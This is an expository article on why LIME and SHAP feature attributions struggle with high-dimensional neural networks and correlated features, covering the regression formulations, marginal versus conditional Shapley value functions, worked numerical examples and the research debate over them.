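# Why LIME and SHAP are poorly suited to high-dimensional neural networks with correlated features

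## How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output for a single input. Both score each feature of the input, such as a patient's age, a word in an e-mail or a patch of a photograph, by how much it contributed to the output. This set of scores is called a feature attribution. In their general form, both methods treat the model as a black box. They alter or hide parts of the input, record how the output changes, and calculate the scores from those changes, so they work on any model that accepts an input and returns a number.

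*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP a year later. SHAP takes a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a team's winnings and applies it to the features of an input. The two have since become the usual tools for explaining predictions. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) compared ten explanation packages by their stars on GitHub, which programmers use to bookmark code, and found that SHAP and LIME had the most.

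People want such scores to reveal flaws that a model's accuracy can hide. In an early example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one post put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group, so the classifier had picked up a quirk of the dataset.

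The dispute is about deep neural networks, which are models built from many layers of simple units. Critics argue that LIME and SHAP work poorly for networks that have very many inputs, have inputs with overlapping information, combine several data sources, or generate outputs such as text or images. Much of their argument depends on exactly what the two methods compute, which takes some notation to explain.

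### The task

Let f be a trained model and x = (x₁, …, x_d) an input with d features. The output f(x) is a single number, which for a classifier is usually the probability or raw score of one class. To explain several classes, a user runs the method once per class. Both methods aim to give each feature xᵢ a score φᵢ that is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

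Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME, SHAP and several older methods share one form. Each replaces f, in the neighbourhood of x, by a much simpler explanation model

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

where z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The set of present features is called a coalition, a word from game theory, and with d features there are 2^d coalitions: four for two features, about a million for twenty. An attribution method has to say what the model's output would be for a coalition, and then boil those outputs down to d scores. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, classify methods by these two choices, the way of removing features and the way of summarising the results. The choices are separate, and an objection to one of them may leave the other untouched.

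Most trained models require a value for every input, so removing a feature requires a convention for what to put in its place.

### LIME, step by step

LIME begins by choosing interpretable features, which may differ from the model's actual inputs. For text, these features usually record whether each word is present, even if the model works on word embeddings (long lists of numbers that represent words). For images, they are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar-looking pixels found by a segmentation algorithm. LIME treats each superpixel as one feature, so a photograph with a few hundred thousand pixels may be reduced to dozens of features.

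Next the software makes altered copies of x. For each copy, the original algorithm randomly chooses how many interpretable features to keep, and then which ones. The software turns the resulting list of ones and zeros back into an input the model can process by deleting the words or greying out the superpixels that were not chosen. It then runs the model on every copy and stores the output.

Each copy then receives a weight for its closeness to x. Ribeiro and colleagues use the kernel

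π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance (cosine distance for text, ordinary Euclidean distance for images) and σ is the kernel width. A narrow kernel makes the explanation depend almost entirely on copies that differ little from x. A wide one gives nearly the same weight to all of them.

The last step is a regression. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

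where the sum runs over the copies and Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity. The original version allows at most K features in the explanation. It selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that drives most coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits the K survivors by weighted least squares. The coefficients of this small linear model are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image network, took around ten minutes.

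"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, identifies two limits of the method. If the model is strongly curved even close to the input x, no linear model g will match it well there, although the user can measure the misfit on the altered copies of x and report it. The chosen features also can't express the reasons for some predictions. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of present and absent superpixels can't explain why.

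For tables of numbers the public software does something rather different, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out in full. By default it cuts the range of each continuous feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. To make an altered copy it picks a bin for every feature, each bin with equal probability, and draws a value inside the bin from a truncated bell curve fitted to the training data there. It does this for one feature at a time, so any correlation between features in the training data disappears from the copies. The interpretable feature z_i is 1 if the copy landed in the same bin as x and 0 otherwise, and the weight depends only on the number of features that landed elsewhere:

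π(z) = exp(−(number of features in a different bin) / 2ν²)

with ν as the kernel width. A copy can therefore be numerically close to x and still count as distant, because it fell just across a bin boundary. The software draws 5,000 copies and fits a ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the coefficients. At the default settings the penalty is so small beside 5,000 data points that the result is practically ordinary weighted least squares. The user sees statements about ranges, of the kind "feature 3 lies between 1.5 and 7.8, and this raised the output".

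Garreau and von Luxburg derive an exact expression for the value such a coefficient approaches as the number of copies grows. The expression simplifies when the kernel is very wide. With p bins per feature, the coefficient of feature i is then p/(p − 1) times the difference between the average output over copies that share x's bin for feature i and the average output over all copies. Both averages are over artificial copies, with the other features scattered across their whole ranges.

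### Shapley values

SHAP starts from a problem in cooperative game theory. A group of players earns a joint payoff, and we must decide how much each player should get, given what every smaller group could have earned alone. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

Write N for the full set of d players and v(S) for the worth of a coalition S. Shapley's answer for player i is

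φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the change in worth when i joins S. The first bracket is a probability. If the players arrive one by one in random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of S are there when i walks in. So the Shapley value is the average marginal contribution of a player over all orders of arrival.

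*Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) writes out the Shapley value formula for three players. Player 1's contribution has a weight of 1/3 when it joins nobody, 1/6 when it joins player 2 alone, 1/6 when it joins player 3 alone, and 1/3 when it joins both. Each very small or very large coalition gets more weight than each mid-sized one because there are fewer coalitions of those sizes.

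The formula is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the worth of the full coalition minus that of the empty one, so nothing is left over.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a player who never changes the worth of any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's score is the sum of that player's scores in the two, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the scores by it.

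Lundberg and Lee restated the result for explanations, replacing the four axioms with local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They concluded that among methods of the additive form g, only Shapley values have all three properties. This theorem is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but it assumes that the function v is already defined, which is not the case for an input to a neural network.

### What "absent" means

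The value function assigns a model output to every coalition. Let S be the features that keep their real values, x_S those values, and R the remaining features. Let X be an input drawn at random from the data.

The marginal value function fills in the absent features with values drawn from the data without regard to the features that stay:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Here E stands for the average over the draws. The conditional value function draws them from their distribution given the features that stay:

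v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose a model uses a patient's height and weight, and weight is absent. The marginal rule draws replacement weights from all patients in the data, while the conditional rule draws them only from patients of the same height. The resulting scores are marginal and conditional Shapley values, which many papers call interventional and observational Shapley values, respectively.

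A simpler rule, common in work on images, replaces the absent features with values from a fixed reference input b, such as all zeros or a grey picture, so that v(S) = f(x_S, b_R). Lin and colleagues write all three rules as an average of the model's output over a distribution for the absent features, and the rules differ only in that distribution. The marginal and conditional rules give the same scores when the features are independent, but generally different ones when they are correlated. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

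The original definition of SHAP uses the conditional expectation, but Lundberg and Lee approximate it in practice by assuming that features are independent, which reduces it to the marginal expectation. They also mention a second shortcut, which treats the model as linear and replaces each absent feature with its average value. A person who runs the standard software with default settings therefore gets marginal Shapley values.

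### KernelSHAP

Computing the Shapley formula directly takes the worth of all 2^d coalitions, and the cost soon becomes prohibitive as features are added. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, gets round this with a fact about regression. Choose φ₀, …, φ_d to minimise

Σ k(S) · [ v(S) − (φ₀ + Σ φ_i for i in S) ]²

over all coalitions, with the weights

k(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

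where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The solution is exactly the Shapley values. This is LIME's regression with a different kernel and no penalty term, and Lundberg and Lee present it that way: they describe LIME's own kernel and penalty as heuristic choices, which do not in general return Shapley values.

LIME's weight falls steadily as more features go missing, whereas the Shapley kernel is symmetric. With ten features, a coalition of one and a coalition of nine both have a Shapley weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. For the empty and full coalitions, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. In practice, the software either treats these two as constraints, so that φ₀ equals v(∅) and the sum of φ₀ and all the scores equals f(x), or gives them a very large weight, such as a million.

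With more than a few features, even the full regression is too large to run, so KernelSHAP samples coalitions. Aas and colleagues give the fullest account of this step, and say they got most of the detail from Lundberg in person because the original paper covered it only briefly. KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to the kernel, adds the empty and full coalitions, and solves the regression on this smaller set. To estimate v(S) for each coalition, it takes a number of rows from the training data, replaces the features in S with their values in x, runs the model on the modified rows and averages the outputs. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 rows for each, one explanation requires 200,000 model evaluations. The result has sampling error from both the coalitions and the rows.

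### One small model, both methods

In this example, the model f = 2a + b + ab has two features, and the input is a = b = 1. An absent feature takes the value 0. The features interact through the term ab, which adds 1 to the output only when both are present. The four coalitions are worth 0 (neither feature), 2 (a alone), 1 (b alone) and 4 (both).

Features a and b can be added in two orders. If a is added first, it contributes 2, and if it is added second, it raises the output from 1 to 4 and so contributes 3. Its score is the average, 2.5. Feature b contributes 1 if added first and 2 if added second, so its score is 1.5. The scores sum to 4, the model's output.

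The axioms lead to the same numbers without any averaging. By linearity, the three terms of f can be scored separately. In the game 2a, feature b is a dummy, so a gets the whole 2. Likewise, b gets the whole 1 in the game b. In the game ab, the two features are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them half. The general proof that the Shapley value is unique is similar, since any game is a sum of simpler games in which a fixed set of players earns a constant if all are present and nothing otherwise.

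KernelSHAP's regression must satisfy φ₀ = 0 and φ_a + φ_b = 4 exactly. Within those constraints, it fits the two single-feature coalitions as closely as possible by minimising (2 − φ_a)² + (1 − φ_b)², up to a constant. The solution is again φ_a = 2.5 and φ_b = 1.5.

If we run LIME on the same four inputs with equal weights, no penalty and no constraints, it fits a plane to the four outputs. The average output is 3 when a is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so the slope for a is 2.5. For b, the averages are 2.5 and 1, so the slope is 1.5. These slopes equal the Shapley values, but the best-fitting plane has an intercept of −0.25, so it predicts 3.75 at the input being explained.

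| Features present | Model output | LIME fit, equal weights | KernelSHAP fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| a only | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| b only | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| a and b | 4 | 3.75 | 4 |

Because the two features interact, no plane passes through all four outputs. LIME spreads the error evenly, a quarter at each point. KernelSHAP matches the outputs exactly when both features are present or both are absent, so all of its error falls on the two points where only one is present.

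The slopes are equal because there are only two features. An equally weighted fit gives each feature its average marginal contribution across all coalitions, counted equally, which is known in game theory as the Banzhaf value. This equals the Shapley value for two features but not necessarily for more, as the weights tabulated by Lin and colleagues show. For example, suppose f = abc, with all three features equal to 1 and absent features set to 0. The Shapley values are 1/3 each. The equally weighted LIME slopes are 1/4 each with an intercept of −1/4, so the fitted model predicts 0.5 where the true output is 1.

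The width of LIME's closeness kernel also changes the slopes, even when the model and input stay the same. In the two-feature model, if each missing feature halves a copy's weight, the scores become about 2.67 and 1.67, and the prediction at the input becomes about 3.89. As the kernel gets narrower still, the scores approach 3 and 2, which are the drops in output when a alone or b alone is missing. They add up to 5, more than the output itself, because the interaction now counts in full for both features.

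Aas and colleagues distinguish the methods by what each compares the prediction with. Suppose a model predicts the probability that a certain driver will crash. Shapley values explain the difference between this driver's probability and the average for everyone with a licence, while LIME explains the difference between this driver's probability and that of similar drivers.

### Other members of the SHAP family

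People often say "SHAP" without naming a version, but the versions differ in ways that affect which criticisms apply. TreeSHAP works only on decision trees and collections of them. It uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values exactly, without sampling coalitions. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. One version of TreeSHAP uses marginal averages, and another estimates conditional averages from how the training data split at the branches.

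For neural networks there are two common shortcuts. DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper as KernelSHAP, builds on an earlier method named DeepLIFT. It compares the activation of each unit in the network with its activation on a reference input, works out Shapley values for the small pieces of the network, and passes them backwards from layer to layer. That is fast, but chaining the pieces together is an approximation, and it assumes independent features too. GradientSHAP uses derivatives. It draws a reference input x′ from the data and a random point on the straight line between x′ and x, and averages over many draws

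(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

with the derivative taken at that point. For the model 2a + b + ab with a reference of zero, this again gives 2.5 and 1.5. For a²b at a = b = 1 it gives 2/3 and 1/3, whereas the Shapley values are 1/2 each, so the method cannot stand in for KernelSHAP in every case.

Objections to sampling error in the choice of coalitions therefore apply to KernelSHAP but not to TreeSHAP. Objections to hybrid inputs, which take some features from x and the rest from another input, also apply directly to KernelSHAP. GradientSHAP evaluates the model on blends of two whole inputs, which may be unrealistic in a different way. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP require access to the network's internals, so someone who can only query the network cannot use them.

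### Data and networks that complicate the picture

Real inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. For example, almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static rather than a photograph. Researchers call the region where real data lie the data manifold, and an input is off-manifold if it would hardly ever occur in real data. If b always equals a in the data for the small model above, then two of its four coalitions, the ones with a single feature present, are off-manifold.

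Multi-view data describe each case with several sources, such as a patient's brain scan and questionnaire. The sources may differ greatly in size (a scan can have many thousands of measurements, a questionnaire perhaps a few dozen answers), and they often contain some of the same information.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a generative network. Its encoder compresses an input into a few latent variables, and its decoder reconstructs the input from them. The output is a whole image or record, but LIME and SHAP explain a single number, so anyone applying them to a VAE must first choose one, such as a latent variable or the size of the reconstruction error.

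## What the mathematics says about correlated features

When features are correlated, a user of Shapley values has to choose between the marginal and conditional rules for filling in absent features. The choice can change the ranking of the features and even the sign of a score. Three small linear models show this. A reader can work out their scores by hand, so the differences cannot come from sampling error or the complexity of a network.

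### A feature that the model does not use

Suppose a model takes two features and returns the first unchanged, so f = x₁. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), their correlation is 0.9, and the input to explain is (1, 1). The average output is 0 and the output here is 1, so the two SHAP scores must add up to 1.

The two rules give different values for only one of the four coalitions, where x₂ is present and x₁ is absent. The marginal rule draws x₁ from the whole dataset, where its average is 0. The conditional rule draws x₁ only from cases in which x₂ equals 1. For standard normal features, the average of x₁ in those cases is the correlation times the value of x₂, or 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

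| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal rule, x₁ adds 1 whether it joins first or second, and x₂ never adds anything, so the scores are (1, 0). Under the conditional rule, x₁ adds 1 if it joins first and 0.1 if it joins second, which averages to 0.55. Feature x₂ adds 0.9 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, which averages to 0.45. So x₂ gets nearly half the credit, although the model's output does not depend on it.

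With correlation ρ, the conditional scores are x₁ − ρx₂/2 and ρx₂/2. At the input (0, 1), the output is 0, which is also the average, and both marginal scores are 0. But if ρ = 0.9, the conditional scores are −0.45 and 0.45. Knowing only that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output to 0.9, and learning that x₁ = 0 brings it back to 0.

If a model uses both correlated features, the conditional rule brings their scores closer together. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), again with standard normal features. The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9 and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional scores are 1, 2.45 and 2.55. The model's weight on x₃ is 1.5 times its weight on x₂, but the conditional score for x₃ is only about 4% higher.

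### Exact copies

Suppose x₂ always equals x₁. The models x₁, x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ then return identical outputs for every real case, so no test on real data could distinguish them.

| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| x₂ | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 1 | (3, −2) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Chen and colleagues note that a feature's marginal score in a linear model is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. With a mean of 0 and a value of 1, the scores equal the coefficients. Under the conditional rule, knowing either copy reveals the other, so whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each copy is first in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2.

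This example shows that no attribution method can meet two reasonable-sounding requirements and still produce scores that add up to the model's output, so a better formula cannot settle the dispute. The first requirement is that a feature the model does not use should get a score of zero. The second is that two models that behave identically on all real data should get identical scores. Under the first requirement, x₂ gets zero in the model x₁, and x₁ gets zero in the model x₂. The second requires the two models to have the same scores, so both features must get zero in both models. Marginal values meet the first requirement, and conditional values meet the second.

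The coefficients that training produces in such a case may have little to do with the data. If a linear model has weights w₁ and w₂ on two identical inputs, gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error) changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays constant. If the random starting weights are 0.3 and −0.1 and the right total is 1, training ends at 0.7 and 0.3, and the marginal scores at (1, 1) depend on the random start. A penalty on squared weights would push both to 0.5. A lasso penalty, which sums absolute weights, is the same for every split of that total in which neither weight is negative.

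Exact copies are rare, but near-copies create almost the same freedom. At a correlation of 0.999, the outputs of x₁ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ differ by a standard deviation of only 0.09, which noise in a test set could easily hide. Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that for many prediction tasks, several models reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman named this general pattern the Rashomon effect. Marginal scores describe the particular model they were computed for, and a second training run could yield different scores.

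### LIME on the same models

LIME has no value function, but its sampling method has a similar effect. If LIME alters the numerical values directly, it scatters x₁ and x₂ independently around (1, 1). All three models are linear, so its linear regression fits them perfectly with any closeness kernel. The coefficients it returns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2), follow the marginal pattern.

LIME's default tabular software replaces each value with an indicator of whether it fell in the same bin as the original, which produces the same pattern of coefficients on a different scale. The software samples each feature's bin independently, so for the model f(x) = x₁, the bin of x₂ does not affect the average output, and its coefficient is zero apart from sampling error. For the model 3x₁ − 2x₂, the coefficients are 3c and −2c, where c depends on how the software cuts and samples the bins.

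Restricting LIME to realistic altered copies of the input leaves its coefficients undetermined when two features are exact duplicates. Every realistic copy then has x₁ = x₂ = t, and the regression has to fit b₁t + b₂t to the output t. Any pair of coefficients that sums to 1 fits exactly, including (1, 0), (3, −2) and (−7, 8). A small ridge penalty will select (0.5, 0.5), which matches the conditional values. A lasso that keeps one feature will select either x₁ or x₂, depending on details of the software. In both cases, the split between the two features depends on the penalty, not the model.

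If the correlation is slightly below 1, the regression has a unique but unstable solution. For a given amount of scatter around the fitted line, a correlation of ρ between two features multiplies the variance of their coefficients by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 10 when ρ is 0.95. A curved model produces this scatter because no straight line fits it exactly. Sarpong and Commey list LIME's sampling distribution among the choices that define an attribution, and when features are correlated, that choice can determine the result.

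### Fifty copies of one signal

Correlation can also hide the most important information in an input. Suppose 50 features are exact copies of one strong signal and a 51st is independent of them. The model's output is the average of the 50 copies plus half of the independent feature. All features have mean 0, and all equal 1 in the case being explained. The signal therefore contributes 1 to the output, and the independent feature contributes 0.5.

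Under the conditional rule, the first copy to join adds 1 and the other 49 add nothing. Each copy has a 1 in 50 chance of being first, so each gets 0.02. The independent feature gets 0.5, so a chart sorted by score would rank it first, with 25 times the score of any copy, although the signal the copies share has twice its effect. Three copies would be enough to put the independent feature first, since each copy would get a third.

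Marginal values give the same ranking here because the model spreads its weight evenly over the copies. If training had put all the weight on one copy, that copy would get a marginal score of 1 and rank first, while its 49 duplicates would get zero. The conditional rule always divides the credit among the copies, whereas the marginal rule does so only if the network spreads its weight over them.

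Adding up the scores of the copies gives 1, the right total for the signal. This repair works because the effects in the example simply add. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that it does not work in general. They start from a model with features A and B, add an exact copy C of B, and compare A's conditional score before and after. Write Δ(A alone) for what A adds when it joins nobody, and Δ(A after B) for what it adds when B's information is already present. Then

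A's score without the copy = ½ Δ(A alone) + ½ Δ(A after B)

A's score with the copy = ⅓ Δ(A alone) + ⅔ Δ(A after B)

The copy contains no new information, but it makes B's information more likely to arrive before A, which changes A's score if A and B interact. Consider the model A × B, where A and B are independent with mean 0, and both equal 1 in the input being explained. Neither feature alone changes the expected output, but together they raise it to 1, so each gets a score of 1/2. If the user adds C, a copy of B, A's score rises to 2/3 and B and C get 1/6 each, so the total for B's information falls from 1/2 to 1/3. With 50 copies in place of one B, A's score would be 50/51 and the copies would share the remaining 1/51.

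Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless-looking feature that always agrees with it, two auditors examining the same function can get different numbers because only one of them counted C as a separate feature. Treating all the copies as a single player restores the equal split, but then someone has to decide which features belong together, and most real features are neither exact copies nor independent.

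### How far the artificial inputs stray

The marginal rule pairs the present features of one case with the absent features of another. The stronger the correlation between features, the more unusual these mixed inputs can be. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.95, the difference x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.05), or 0.32, in the data. If the software takes x₁ from one randomly chosen case and x₂ from another, the standard deviation rises to √2, or 1.41. The two features differ by more than 1 in nearly half of the mixed inputs, compared with about one in 640 cases in the data.

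Some mixed inputs are impossible rather than just rare. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data in which the marginal rule can combine a marital status of "never married" with the family relationship "husband". Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the software keeps x₁ and x₂ but draws x₃ from elsewhere, x₃ will almost certainly not equal their product. A linear model extrapolates to such inputs in a straight line, but a network's outputs there can be almost anything because training did not constrain them.

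The rule also allows different ways of breaking the correlations. KernelSHAP takes all absent features from the same row of data, which preserves the correlations among them. Other methods draw each absent feature separately. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares the two for the model x₁x₂, where the features are both 0 in half of the cases and both 1 in the other half. At (1, 1), the scores add up to the model's output of 1 minus its average output. That average is 0.5 if the absent features come from one row and 0.25 if they come from separate rows, so the scores add up to 0.5 and 0.75 respectively.

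### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal argument for the marginal rule. They distinguish a real-world feature, such as a person's height, from the number entered into a program. Taller people tend to weigh more, but typing in a greater height does not change the weight entered. They argue that we should explain what the program does by asking what happens when someone changes its inputs.

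They express this with the do-operator, a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal reasoning. E[Y | X₁ = x₁] is the average of Y among cases in which X₁ happens to equal x₁. E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] is the average of Y after someone sets X₁ to x₁. Setting one input of a program leaves the distribution of the other inputs as it was, so

E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

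where Y is the program's output, S the features that someone sets and R the rest. The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is why many papers call marginal Shapley values "interventional". The derivation requires no knowledge of how height and weight influence each other in the world. It requires only that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any program.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the original definition of SHAP is wrong to use conditional expectations, and that the software's shortcut is correct. On this view, researchers such as Aas, Jullum and Løland, who estimate the conditional expectation more accurately, are estimating the wrong quantity.

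Their experiments add little to the argument. They compared marginal and conditional Shapley values on linear models with 3 and 10 simulated features, and on models that predict one randomly chosen measurement from three others in a smartphone motion dataset. Marginal values had smaller errors, but error was measured as the distance from the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean. For a linear model, that product is the marginal Shapley value, so someone who favours conditional values would not accept it as the truth.

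Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional values on other grounds. There are many ways to turn a model into a game, and Shapley's axioms, which hold for the game, may fail for the model. In their example, the model is 100x + y, and the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. The conditional score of y is about +16 for the input (1, 0) and about −8 for the input (1, 1). Increasing y always raises the model's output, yet here it changes the score of y from positive to negative. This happens because y = 0 occurs only together with x = 1, so a user who learns that y = 0 can infer a large output.

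Sundararajan and Najmi also show that calculating conditional averages directly from the training rows that match the input can give every feature the same score, regardless of the model. With continuous features, often no other row matches even one of the input's values. The first feature added then accounts for the entire prediction, and each feature is added first equally often. In a test on 442 diabetes patients, they trained a linear model that used only three of ten features. The conditional method gave non-zero scores to the other seven, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Averaging over similar rows fixes this, but the scores then depend on how similar the rows have to be. The sign reversal in 100x + y is a more fundamental problem because it occurs even when the conditional averages are exact.

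Sundararajan and Najmi propose an alternative, Baseline Shapley, which replaces absent features with the values of one reference input. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms about the model itself. For example, unused features must score zero, and if a feature has a consistently positive effect, its score must never fall when its value rises. The user has to choose the reference. For a rejected loan applicant, it could be a person of the same age with a better record, so that age scores zero and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. Baseline Shapley still evaluates the model on inputs that mix real and reference values, and Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that for images this creates unrealistic blends of black pixels and real ones.

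### The case for conditional values

Conditional values measure how an observer's best guess about the output changes as the observer learns the features one by one, which makes the sign reversal look less like a mistake. In the model 100x + y, learning that y = 1 lowers the expected output from about 67 to 51, so a negative score accurately reflects what y = 1 reveals. In the model f = x₁, someone who knows only x₂ can predict the output quite well, and the score of 0.45 reflects this.

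From this point of view, x₁, x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ should also get the same scores when the features are copies, because the three formulas differ only for inputs that never occur. By the same reasoning, if a bank or a hospital will only apply the model to real people, its behaviour on impossible people should not count. Frye and colleagues use the conditional rule throughout their work for this reason, and criticise the marginal rule for evaluating a model far from its training data.

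Credit for unused features can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using data on 25,535 people from a US health survey. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal score was zero. When they added it to the list of features to explain, it received a nonzero conditional score because it correlates with the features the model used. They suggest using such scores to find indirect dependence on a sensitive attribute that developers have deliberately left out. Ferrara (2026) notes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that removing a protected attribute does not guarantee equal treatment, because other features can stand in for it.

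However, a conditional score cannot show how the dependence arises. If x₁ is a protected attribute and x₂ is a perfect stand-in for it, the models f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂ get identical scores, although only the first uses the protected attribute. A regulator may care a great deal about the difference. Chen and colleagues add that an ordinary correlation analysis would also reveal stand-ins, without Shapley values.

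Computing exact conditional Shapley values for d features also requires estimating a conditional distribution from data for each of the 2^d coalitions. The explanation then depends on a second statistical model, which may have its own errors.

### Letting the purpose decide

Chen and colleagues argue that neither rule is correct in general. They describe marginal values as "true to the model" and suited to questions about a particular model, and conditional values as "true to the data" and suited to questions about the process that generated the data. They support each claim with an experiment.

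For the first half, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults on data from LendingClub, an online lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set the features to their average values one by one, up to ten, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The marginal ranking lowered the prediction much faster. The design guaranteed that no other ranking could do better at each step, because in a linear model of the log-odds, a feature's marginal score is exactly the change from setting it to its average.

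The test also leaves out two difficulties that real applicants would face. They cannot always change one feature without changing others, and many models are not linear. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the second difficulty with the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x gets a score of +2. Someone who wanted a higher output might conclude from this score that x should rise further, but 2 is already the model's maximum.

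For the second half, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and discard the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values found more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values gave some credit to genes that the lasso had discarded. This is better evidence than the loan test, since neither kind of Shapley value defines the right answer here.

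But they found that changing the model could do the same job. An elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, gave similar results with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. So a researcher can spread the credit in either the explanation or the model. With a large neural network, the researcher may not control how training spreads the weight, so the elastic net's advantage may not carry over.

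Kumar and colleagues interpret the same disagreement as a reason to distrust both rules. They call the choice a "catch-22" because the conditional rule requires a further model of how the features are related, while the marginal rule depends on outputs for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Chen and colleagues reply that each quantity has a clear meaning in the right setting. This is convincing for a linear model, whose behaviour is equally simple on and off the data. For a neural network, being "true to the model" includes describing parts of the function that nobody intended or will use. Those parts may interest someone debugging the software, but probably not a patient who wants to know why a scan led to a diagnosis.

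Kumar and colleagues identify a further problem that does not depend on correlation. If a model multiplies independent features with mean zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever the feature's value. With feature values of 10 and 0.1, for example, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Both rules give this result, so choosing one over the other does not avoid the problem.

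### Adding a causal graph

Some researchers try to avoid choosing between marginal and conditional values by adding information about causes in the world. In the first example, it might matter whether x₂ causes x₁, x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both. Neither kind of value depends on which of these is true.

Frye and colleagues propose asymmetric Shapley values, which keep the conditional value function, drop the symmetry axiom, and average only over orders in which known causes join before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁ in the model f = x₁, then x₂ always joins first and the scores are (0.1, 0.9). If x₁ causes x₂, the scores are (1, 0). The user does not need to know every causal relationship. Knowing that one feature precedes another rules out some orders, and the rest get equal weight.

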